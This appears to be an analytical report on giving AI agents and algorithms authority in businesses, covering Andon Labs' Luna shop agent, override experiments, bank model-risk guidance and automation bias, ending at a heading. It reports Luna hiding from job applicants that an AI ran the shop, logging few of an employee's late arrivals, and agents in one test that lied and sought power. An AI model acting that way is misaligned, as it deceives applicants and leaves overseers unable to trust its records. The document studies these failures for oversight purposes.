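Zillow's analysts could see that its offers looked high, but when a language-model agent runs a whole business, it makes many small decisions that nobody reads. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on 1 April 2026 to test this. It gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff after interviews of 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

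*On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and shifts, most without human input. Luna refers a matter to people, whom it calls "the Board", when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is uncertain about strategy.

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that its agent Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's logs show that people were closely involved, although the headline of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (*Time*, 2026) suggests that the agent acted alone.

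Luna had written an employee handbook that allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and shorter hours or dismissal if the lateness continued, but it then lost track of the handbook. The employee began arriving late almost every day and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which quotes the logs, reports that Luna excused the lateness and once told the employee it was "no problem at all". Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder.

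Staff at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found the attendance policy and proposed a verbal warning, because its records showed no earlier formal step. The staff told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, and it recommended dismissal instead. The staff reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

News reports differ on the model used and on earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that Luna had given progressive warnings for months. Andon Labs' announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), names Claude Opus 4.8. Luna's log, as Andon Labs published it, contains the phrase "no prior formal step on file". Andon Labs' version is more reliable on both points because it had direct access to the records.

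Luna could refer difficult matters to people, but it did not treat the lateness as one. An instruction to ask when uncertain does not help if the agent has not recognised the problem. Andon Labs also has a monitoring system that alerts staff when Luna breaks its instructions, but the system may miss a lapse like this one because Luna wrote the attendance rule itself. Once staff did step in, a single new fact turned a warning into a dismissal, so the people who chose what to tell Luna greatly influenced the outcome.

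Andon Labs later replayed the dismissal with seven leading models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company had not been sure beforehand that current models would make such a decision, but wrote in its announcement that "most models would have done the same". The replay is useful evidence of what models decide once someone has raised the question, but Luna's failure was that it did not raise it unprompted. The problem persisted in July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee gave notice of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue", News Anyway reports.

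### What Luna did with an incomplete goal

Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit but did not specify how patient it should be with staff. Luna was lenient by default. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner.

Other defaults were less favourable to applicants and staff. Luna did not mention in its job adverts that an AI ran the shop, because saying so would "likely deter good applicants". The magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it hired. The shop has so few employees that the gap could reflect experience or duties, but an ordinary employer would want to check that before paying anyone.

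Luna has not made a profit, which was the only goal it was given. The shop has made sales, but its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV. That is a drop of about $7,800 a month, slightly more than the shop's monthly rent of $7,500. If the rent comes out of Luna's account, the shop has nearly covered its other costs. If Andon Labs pays the rent or wages separately, the shop's losses are larger than the drop in its balance. The Next Web reports that Andon Labs never expected a profit.

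Some of the shop's problems were ordinary incompetence. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. Two doctors who visited in June found that Luna was offline and that the employee did not have permission to take payment. They spent about two weeks buying two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could have solved the problem in a minute, but authority had been divided so that no one could make a sale when Luna was unavailable.

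### Related shop experiments

Andon Labs had already tried agents in smaller businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and let agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). In Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic, staff persuaded an agent to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. A better model, along with tools for tracking customers and stock, later eliminated most of the loss-making weeks, but Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors.

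At the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a vending machine and another acted as chief executive. Futurism's *King Claudius* reports that the team ended the arrangement after three weeks. A second agent provides little check if people can mislead it in the same way as the first.

A more ruthless agent is not necessarily more profitable. In an Andon Labs test where agents competed with each other, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone, whereas the Opus models lied and sought power, according to a summary by Distill Intelligence. Misconduct did not improve results in that test, though it might in a market where customers and suppliers are slower to notice it. A firm that ranks agents only by profit would not know whether the one it chose had behaved honestly.

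Agents seem to do better at narrower tasks. An executive told Clark that his company's agents were performing well at forecasting demand for thousands of products and monitoring stock. Someone can check the results of these tasks within days, whereas nobody had given Luna a measure of good management.

### Tests before launch

A firm can discover many of these problems cheaply by running the model alongside its existing process without acting on the output. The grocery chain could spend six weeks recording what a new model would have ordered and comparing it with the managers' orders and each day's sales. Someone should review the largest disagreements one by one to see whether the model or the manager was right. The trial should include at least one unusual period, such as a public holiday, because six ordinary weeks reveal little about unusual days.

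A parallel run would not have protected the house-buying company. No owner would yet have been choosing which offers to accept, so the company's estimates would have matched sale prices on average and passed the test. When other people respond to a firm's decisions, the firm also needs a small live trial. Suppose the company buys 25 houses and the resale prices vary randomly around the true values with a standard deviation of $20,000. The average overpayment would have a standard error of about $4,700, so an overpayment of $16,000 would be easy to detect. The trial would cost about $400,000, compared with a loss of $16 million on 1,000 houses.

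The firm should also test the model on extreme scenarios, for example by altering last year's data so that demand halves, prices stop rising, a competitor closes or a data feed repeats yesterday's figures. Before each run, someone who knows the business should write down what a sensible response would look like, because people otherwise tend to find reasons to accept whatever the model produces. The firm should run a pricing model against a copy of itself and several simple rival rules for at least a few dozen rounds. This test would have exposed the spiral in lamp prices within minutes.

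The most revealing cases for an agent are those in which two goals conflict. For a shop like Andon Market, they might include the following:

| Case | Goals in conflict |
|---|---|
| The only employee who can open on Sunday has been late three times this month | Applying the attendance policy and keeping the shop open |
| A good applicant has not realised that the manager is an AI | Filling the job and being open with applicants |
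| A supplier offers a large discount on 1,000 units of a product that sells slowly | Lower unit cost and keeping enough cash |
| A customer wants to pay while the payment system is down | Making the sale and following the payment rules |

The firm can run each case many times, as Park did with business dilemmas, and change one detail at a time, such as whether the late employee has been warned. It should also hide some cases in the agent's ordinary work instead of asking about them directly. Luna gave a reasonable answer about lateness as soon as staff asked, so a direct question would have made it look like a competent manager.

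Such tests need to last long enough for the agent to lose track of things. Andon Labs designed its simulation Vending-Bench to measure whether language models stay coherent while running a business over a long period. A firm can run a similar test by giving the agent a rule on the first simulated day, adding several weeks of routine messages, and then checking whether the agent still applies the rule without a reminder.

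Before each test, the firm should decide which result would stop the launch. For a house-buying model, this could be an average resale loss of more than $5,000 in the live trial. It should not be a shortfall in purchases, because the easiest way to buy more houses is to pay too much for them.

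## Deciding how much authority the model gets and when people may overrule it

Once a model has passed its tests, a firm may get better decisions by not overruling it. People often overrule a model for poor reasons and inconsistently, so two managers with the same forecast may place very different orders. Reviewing the model's suggestions also takes time. At 30 seconds for each suggested order, a manager in the Ontario study would need nearly 17 hours to go through a typical store's 2,000 products once.

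The abstract of *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on store ordering, describes managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. People who set prices may do no better. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its staff adjust prices locally, and a later analysis estimated that central prices, optimised for each market, could have raised its profits by up to 27%. The company never tried those prices, so experiments are better evidence than this estimate.

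### Overrides at a car parts retailer

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where a data-driven tool made stocking recommendations and corporate buyers, known as merchants, could override them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the test as a randomised controlled trial. Random assignment matters because people tend to override a model in unusual cases, so simply comparing overridden decisions with the rest would partly compare hard cases with easy ones.

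*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants' overrides of an automated tool lowered profitability by 5.77%. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

A likely explanation is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is growing, while a merchant may know which new cars are selling well and will soon need parts. For a product with ten years of steady sales, most of what the merchant knows is already in the data. The experiment provides stronger evidence about where the merchants helped than about why.

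Other work on retail supports this. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, in FM Magazine, describes an automotive parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts but can stock only about 25,000 in an average store. With so many products, a model will have little data on some of them. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises a study of a large retailer in which managers improved on the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but did harm when they acted under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

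### Good and bad overrides at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested price overrides on a much bigger scale. Its algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a deeper one. These managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

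The first experiment, described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), covered about 32,000 products. The researchers compared the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, and selected the overrides that looked worst. They then blocked these overrides for some of the products, and profits rose.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products from the whole range, and this time the researchers blocked all overrides. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly. The overrides with the best predictions had been raising profit, so the ban removed good decisions along with bad ones.

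These results suggest that a firm can let people override its algorithm and still screen their overrides. However, Zalando's screen relies on the algorithm's predictions, which are least reliable when a manager knows something that the algorithm does not. The screen worked on average, but it could still block the most valuable override. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which had a commercial interest both in getting the answer right and in having a pricing system that looked good.

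### Knowledge that the model lacks

Managers sometimes override a model because it leaves out part of their work. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Managers regularly changed the automated order advice, typically by moving orders from busy days to quieter ones, because the system did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves.

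Van Donselaar and colleagues used the managers' changes to develop a way to adjust the advice automatically. Huelden and colleagues describe an earlier pricing experiment in which researchers similarly built an automated version of a company's salespeople from their past prices, and its recommendations raised profits. When people's corrections follow a pattern, a firm can therefore add the pattern to the model and keep overrides for events nobody could have programmed in advance.

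### Binding and optional algorithms

The right to override also affects whether people use a model. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this in a laboratory with 300 participants. Each participant played five pricing games of many rounds, and in each game two participants acted as competing firms. Every round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The firm with the lower price won all 60 customers, who would pay at most 4, and firms with equal prices shared them.

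One group of 100 set their own prices. Another 100 could hand their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game but could not take it back until the game ended. The last 100 could ask the algorithm for advice and ignore it in any round. The algorithm had learned in simulations to charge 4, which gives two firms the highest joint profit. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round and then returned to 4.

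| Group | Average use of the algorithm | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Binding algorithm | 53% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Optional advice | 82% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

People were much more willing to use the algorithm when they could overrule it, which matches earlier research on forecasting, but they then lost most of the benefit. Each firm earned 120 points a round when both used the binding algorithm, but about 69 when both used the advisory version, because they often departed from its recommendations. They frequently refused to charge 1 after a price war, so the algorithm kept recommending 1 and prices stayed low.

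With the binding algorithm, the problem was that often only one of the two firms used it. In about a third of those markets, the human rival repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then set a price of 1 to reset it. This earned the rival an average of 105 points a round, less than the 120 from simply charging 4, so the motive seems to have been to beat the other player. Users of the algorithm who faced this tactic earned about 21 points a round, compared with 90 for those who did not.

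The game was much simpler than a real market, and few firms would tell their staff to follow an algorithm that keeps prices high at customers' expense. The overrides were mistakes that reduced the firms' profits, but they also lowered the prices customers paid, a benefit that a study measuring only profit would not show.

### When checking is worth its cost

A firm that cannot check every decision needs to know where checking is most useful. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies AI systems that do well on some tasks and badly on others that look similar. Its argument applies to any model whose reliability varies from case to case.

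Suppose a perfect answer from the model is worth 1, and doing the task without the model is worth 0. If the model's expected squared error on a task is *v*, using it is worth 1 − *v*/*q*, where *q* is the expected squared error above which the firm would be better off without the model. *q* is small when mistakes are expensive.

Let *R* be *q* divided by the model's average error. A firm that uses the model for everything gets 1 − 1/*R* on average, so it benefits only if *R* is above 1. If someone can tell before each task how large the error is likely to be, the firm can use the model only when *v* is below *q*. It then avoids every task on which the model would do harm, so even a poor model has some value.

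Compared with using the model for everything, checking is worth more the worse the model is. But a firm with a bad model can also stop using it, which costs nothing. The useful comparison is therefore with the better of those two simple policies, using the model always or never. Gans's formulas give the following values:

| *R* | Always use the model | Use it only where a check finds it reliable | Gain over the better of "always" and "never" |
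|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

When *R* is below 1, a better model gives the checker more good answers to pick out, so checking becomes more valuable as the model improves. When *R* is above 1, the firm would use the model even without checking, and a better model leaves fewer bad answers to catch. The gain from checking peaks at *R* = 1, where the model is on the edge of being good enough to use unchecked. If a check costs 0.1 per task, it is worthwhile when *R* is 0.5 or 1, but not when *R* is 2 or 4.

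Because *R* depends on the cost of mistakes as well as on accuracy, the same model may need checking for one decision but not for another. Suppose the grocery chain's demand model is equally accurate for bread and wedding cakes, and *R* is 4 for bread. If the chain can tolerate only a quarter as much error on wedding cakes, *R* is 1 for cakes. A person should then check the cake orders but not the bread orders.

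The calculation assumes a perfect checker. Real reviewers miss errors, partly because of automation bias, and each miss reduces the value of checking. But Gans's checker only decides whether to use the model, so a reviewer who can also correct the model's answer may be worth more than the table shows.

A firm can also overestimate *R* if it tests the model with one question for each type of task, because such a test gives too little weight to the broad areas where the model is weak. Gans compares the model to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. In Gans's basic case, the test makes *R* look twice as high as it is in use. Testing the model on a random sample of the firm's actual decisions avoids this error.

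People who learn where a model is weak may stop using it there, and so never discover that a newer version has improved. The firm should repeat the test after each major update, including on tasks that staff now do themselves.

### Why the most-used model may make a worse team

Heavy use of a model does not prove that it works well with people, though a vendor may present it as proof. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows this mathematically. In the setting it studies, a person looks at each case and either decides alone or hands the decision over completely. The person and the model have different information, and the person knows from experience which of the two does better in each kind of case the person can recognise.

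In a simple version of the grocery chain example, a store manager knows whether there is a street festival, and the model's inputs include whether it will be sunny. The store needs 10 extra loaves on a sunny day without a festival, 50 on a sunny festival day, and none on a dull day, with or without a festival. Suppose all four combinations of weather and festival are equally common, and the firm uses squared error.

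Without the model, the manager orders 5 extra loaves on ordinary days and 25 on festival days, in each case halfway between the two possible needs. The average squared error is 25 on ordinary days and 625 on festival days. The designer can choose how many extra loaves the model orders when it expects sun, and the manager then uses the model wherever it does better.

| Model | Extra loaves when sunny | When the manager uses it | Average error of the team |
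|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate alone | 30 | Festivals only | 112.5 |
| Used most often | 17 | Every day | 284.5 |
| Best teammate | 50 | Festivals only | 12.5 |

The second model orders 7 loaves too many on sunny ordinary days and 33 too few on sunny festival days. Both results are slightly better than the manager's own, so the manager always uses it. The third model would order 50 loaves on ordinary days, when the store needs 10. But the manager never uses it on those days, and it is always right on festival days. The designer improves the team's results by not trying to make the model accurate on days the manager can handle.

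Greenwood and colleagues give a larger example in which the team's error falls from 54.5 with the best standalone model to 5.33 with the model that works best in a team. The second model would do worse than the first if it handled every case alone. A firm that picks a model by its accuracy on all cases, or by how often staff use it, may therefore choose the wrong one.

Finding the best teammate can take too much computation to be practical when there are many kinds of cases. A designer can instead see where people use the model, retrain it on those cases and repeat. In the bread example, the manager uses the most accurate standalone model only at festivals, and retraining it on festival days produces the best teammate in one step. This method does not always work, but in the researchers' simulations it came close to the best result as the number of relevant facts grew.

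The theory relies on the manager knowing when to hand over. A model built for festivals is dangerous if a new manager uses it every day, or if the chain later removes the manager from the process. If the manager can enter festivals into the system, the chain can have one model that is right on all four kinds of day, so designing around missing information makes sense only when people cannot easily pass it on.

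### Dividing authority between the model and people

A firm can set the model's authority separately for each type of decision, based on the stakes, how easily the firm can reverse a mistake, how much relevant past data it has, and what relevant information people have that the model lacks.

The stakes depend on how long a mistake lasts as well as on its size. A fault that wastes £40 of bread a day costs £80 if staff notice after two days and £3,600 if nobody notices for 90. If a firm can spot and undo a mistake quickly, the model can usually act first and people can review the results later. Otherwise, as when dismissing an employee, a person needs to decide beforehand.

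Past data help only if they come from similar conditions. Ten years of sales data are little help in predicting sales at a shop whose main competitor closed last week. In such cases the firm can give people more authority for a fixed period and return it to the model once enough new data are available.

Asking for a specific fact is a good way to find out whether someone has information the model lacks. A manager who wants to raise an order of 400 needs a reason such as a street festival on Friday, not just a feeling that 400 is low. The manager need not choose the new quantity, and could instead report the festival and let the model estimate its effect from earlier festivals.

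| Decision at the grocery chain | Stakes and reversibility | Relevant past data | What people may know | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily order for ordinary bread | Low; over by the next day | Years of sales | Local events | The model, unless the store manager reports an event |
| First order for a new cake | Low; the chain can correct the next order | Only similar products | Advertising plans | The buyer, with a range from the model |
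| Weekly prices | Moderate; customers may remember a bad price | Plenty, unless a competitor has opened or closed | Competitors' plans | The model within set limits; the pricing manager beyond them |
| Dismissing an employee | High; often impossible to undo | Few comparable cases | The employee's circumstances | A manager who has heard the employee |

Limits on the model's actions can prevent absurd results without anyone checking each decision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall a textbook that automated pricing took to $23 million and thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum and maximum price would have prevented both. Zalando's algorithm has a maximum discount and a maximum change from one week to the next. Such limits do not catch mistakes that look normal, such as an order that is 15%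 too high every day.

The firm should also consider the incentives of whoever can overrule the model. A sales manager who benefits from a low forecast should not be able to lower it alone. Employees who decide whether to delegate a task can have a similar conflict of interest, because delegating saves them effort while the firm pays for the errors. Gans shows that such employees will delegate some tasks that the firm would rather they did themselves.

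A firm can test whether it has divided authority well by copying Zalando and randomly leaving some proposed overrides unused, except where safety is involved. The test needs more cases than a single store is likely to have. If an override changes profit by £2 on average and the standard deviation is £20, the firm needs about 800 used and 800 unused overrides before the difference is twice its standard error. A chain can pool results from all its stores, and compare new products with old ones as Kesavan and Kushwaha did.

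### Overruling a forecast and changing a trade-off

In most of these studies, people competed against a model towards a goal someone had already chosen, usually profit. The car parts experiment is evidence that, for established products, merchants made less profitable choices than the tool. It doesn't show how much waste a firm should accept to avoid an empty shelf, because that depends on what the firm values. A firm may have good reason to stop its staff changing individual forecasts, but it still needs people who can change that trade-off.

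The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to a changed order. Suppose a chain considers one missing loaf as bad as two leftover loaves. If Friday demand is around 400 loaves with a standard deviation of 40, the chain should order 417. One store manager raises the order to 440 every Friday because she hates turning customers away.

She has no information that the forecast lacks, so researchers studying overrides would count her changes as errors. But 440 is the 84% quantile, so ordering that many treats one missing loaf as being as bad as about five leftover ones. If she is right about that, every store with similar customers should order more, and if she is wrong, she should stop changing her orders. The chain won't settle the question as long as she only changes her own orders.

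The supermarket managers whom van Donselaar and colleagues studied were in a similar position. By moving orders to quieter days, they accounted for a cost that the system had left out, which changed the trade-off more than the forecast. At Zalando, blocking all overrides reduced revenue without a significant change in profit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much Zalando values revenue for its own sake, which an experiment cannot determine.

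The chain should therefore let a store manager change one order by reporting a fact, such as a festival, but let only the decision owner change how the model weighs waste against shortages. A change to that weighting then applies to every store it suits and goes into the written list of trade-offs. On the override screen, managers can indicate whether they have information the model lacks or disagree with its objective. Disagreements should go to the decision owner, as should any run of overrides in the same direction on ordinary days.

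The decision owner should not pursue a goal by altering the forecast, as Zillow's managers allegedly did when they raised its house-price forecasts to meet a purchase target. If the chain wants fuller shelves, it should raise the order quantile and leave the demand estimate at 400, so that everyone else who uses the forecast still gets an unaltered estimate.

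## Reviewing a model's decisions after it is in use

Costs, customers and data keep changing after a decision owner sets an order quantile, so managers have to check periodically whether the model is still accurate and whether the firm still wants the trade-off. They can easily confuse these two checks because both can start from the same report.

Suppose the grocery chain orders bread at the 67% quantile, so a store with an accurate forecast should sell out on about one day in three. The tills record whether the bread sold out, though not how many customers left without it. Over 90 days, the store should sell out about 30 times, and if the days are independent, the count will fall between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time. A store that sells out on 50 of those days has a forecast that is too low.

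A store that sells out on exactly 30 days has passed the accuracy review. But selling out that often is right only while one missing loaf is as bad as two leftover ones. If a new charge on food waste doubles the cost of a leftover loaf, a missing loaf and a leftover one become equally bad, and the best order for a typical Friday falls from 417 loaves to 400. The charge would not change the accuracy report.

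| | Is the model still accurate? | Does the firm still want the trade-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sell-outs compared with the expected number | Current costs of waste and lost customers |
| Who can answer | An analyst | The decision owner |
| What should prompt a review | Results outside the expected range | A change in costs, products, competitors or law |
| Remedy | Correct or replace the forecast | Change the quantile and leave the forecast alone |

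Similarly, a legal commentary published by Mondaq argues that staff at financial firms need to understand an AI process and ask whether its results still fit the firm's purpose.

### The US bank regulators' guidance

Banking has the most developed public example of a review system. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies and known as SR 26-2, covers models from development to ongoing monitoring. Three of its ideas are useful to any firm.

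A model's materiality depends on its exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions, and its purpose, meaning how important the use is. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to record that the model exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. The grocery chain's bread forecast became more material when human resources began using it to warn store managers, although its code and accuracy had not changed. The guidance treats even some accurate models as risky because they can be misused in this way.

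Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. All three are necessary. The planner who built the bread forecast has the expertise but is judging their own work, and an outside consultant may correctly identify a fault but be unable to get it fixed. The Federal Reserve's earlier guidance, from 2011, suggests assessing standing by checking whether reviews have led to changes in models.

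Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Reviewers should check for patterns as well as totals. A store with 30 sell-outs in 90 days looks normal, but if 24 of them fell on the 26 Fridays and Saturdays, the forecast is too low for those days and too high for the rest of the week.

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance and is much shorter. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions in detail.

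| | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks most affected | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Overrides | Track them and analyse their results | No specific advice |
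| What counts as a model | Broad, including methods based partly on judgement | Complex quantitative methods only |

Because SR 26-2 is not enforceable, regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. According to Orrick, banks had invested heavily in complying with the 2011 version, and industry feedback suggested that it was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), notes that small community banks need not validate their models every year.

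A firm outside banking can borrow from either version, but the withdrawn one is more useful because it explains what to do with overrides. The firm should also review simple arithmetic and fixed rules, which the new definition of a model leaves out. The bread forecast would probably count as a model, but the rule "order the 67% quantile" and the 5% tolerance band might not, even though they determine the trade-offs.

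The OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026, covering generative AI and AI agents, which SR 26-2 excludes. It is not binding on banks either. Under it, a system's risk depends more on what the system can do than on how sophisticated it is. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports, as an example, that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with its prompts or its vendor's updates.

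### A review routine

The routine starts with an inventory that should have one line for each use of a model. The bread forecast needs three lines, for ordering, sales targets and warnings to managers, because it can suit one use and not another. Each line should name the decision owner, the data the model needs and any other model that depends on it. With such a list, the chain could have noticed that its evening discounts were feeding extra sales into the demand forecast.

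For each use, the firm then compares predictions with outcomes. It should write down the range it expects before looking at the results. In a chain of 400 stores, about 20 will fall outside a 95% range by chance every quarter, so the analyst should start with the stores furthest outside it. When outcomes take years to arrive, the 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures that begin soon after launch. For example, a streaming service that raises its price can count cancellations after two weeks.

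The firm should also record every override, with the reason and the result. Under the 2011 guidance, a model probably needs revision if people override it often or if their overrides consistently improve its results. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking its decisions.

Review dates belong in the written list of trade-offs, and a year is a sensible maximum for any model that matters. Certain events should bring the date forward:

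- a change in costs, the product range, competitors or the law
- a new use for the model's output
- an update by the vendor
- results outside the expected range
- a run of overrides in the same direction.

Lastly, the firm needs a way to stop the model. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems. Turning off the bread model is easy, but the stores still need bread the next morning. The chain could reuse the order from the same day a week earlier, and it should test this in a few stores before an emergency. Stopping a model also leaves earlier commitments in place. When Zillow closed Zillow Offers, for example, it had already agreed to buy more houses.

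### Why complaints are poor evidence of error

Many firms learn about mistakes mainly from complaints and appeals. Suppose a model refuses 100,000 claims, customers appeal 0.2% of the refusals, and 90% of those appeals succeed. These proportions resemble those alleged in the lawsuit over nH Predict. If the appeal decisions are right, the firm knows that 180 of the refusals were wrong and 20 were correct.

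Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions, 200 are appealed, and 180 of those turn out to be wrong. The model's overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the other decisions were correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Neither the 180 errors nor the 90% error rate among appeals shows whether the model is excellent or terrible. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others with equally strong cases may be too ill or too busy.

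A random sample of 400 refusals would tell the firm far more. If reviewers judge each case correctly, the 95% margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. This hardly depends on whether the model refused 100,000 claims or a million. If the reviewers find 40 wrong refusals, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Between 7,000 and 13,000 refusals would then be wrong, of which appeals had revealed 180.

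A sample of this size is less useful for rare errors and small groups. If the reviewers find no mistakes, the error rate could still be about 0.75%, or 750 wrong refusals. If only 20 of the 400 cases come from customers over 80, the margin of error for that group is about 22 points. A firm worried about those customers should draw a separate sample of them.

The firm should sample approvals too, because customers rarely complain about a payment they should not have received. Staff have the same bias. The 2011 guidance says that a model's users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a sales team is more likely to report a target that is too high than one that is too low. Complaints are still worth reading, since they can reveal a kind of error nobody had thought to look for.

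### Automation bias

The value of reviewing a sample of decisions depends on how well the reviewers find a model's mistakes, and automation bias makes them worse at it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people are held accountable for the result.

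Wrong suggestions from a model can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
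|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, so the figures do not apply directly to hospitals. But they show that even very experienced people can give up a judgement they would otherwise have got right.

Doctors also missed errors when they edited AI-drafted replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors. According to an epocrates summary, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so a firm can't rely on reviewers' opinions of how well the process works.

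In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to each check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against the original tables in company reports. AI had supposedly extracted the figures, and the researchers had planted several kinds of error. People corrected 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for which figures to use. A firm's reviewers may likewise notice an order for 4,170 loaves instead of 417 but miss a plausible order that follows an outdated policy.

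A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, which is a reason not to leave the review to a model's strongest supporters. People made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because this requirement also prevented some mistaken corrections. Still, a firm that wants reviewers to make more corrections should keep its override form short.

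### Signs of an empty review

A firm can have a formal review process that doesn't affect any decision. Three signs of this are easy to find in the firm's records: reviewers agree with the model almost every time, spend only seconds on each case, and go months without reversing a decision.

None of these is proof, because reviewers would also agree with a very good model almost all the time. Carefully checking a random sample of the model's original recommendations can show whether reviewers are missing errors. Suppose reviewers change 0.5% of a model's decisions, but a check of 400 recommendations finds that 8% are wrong. Even if every change was right, the reviewers are catching at most one error in 16.

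Time per case is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short. A reviewer who approves 960 cases in an eight-hour day spends an average of 30 seconds on each, which is not enough if the file takes ten minutes to read. The National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework treats high-volume approvals as a threat to effective oversight. But more time does not guarantee a better review. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether their answer was right or wrong.

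### Testing the reviewers

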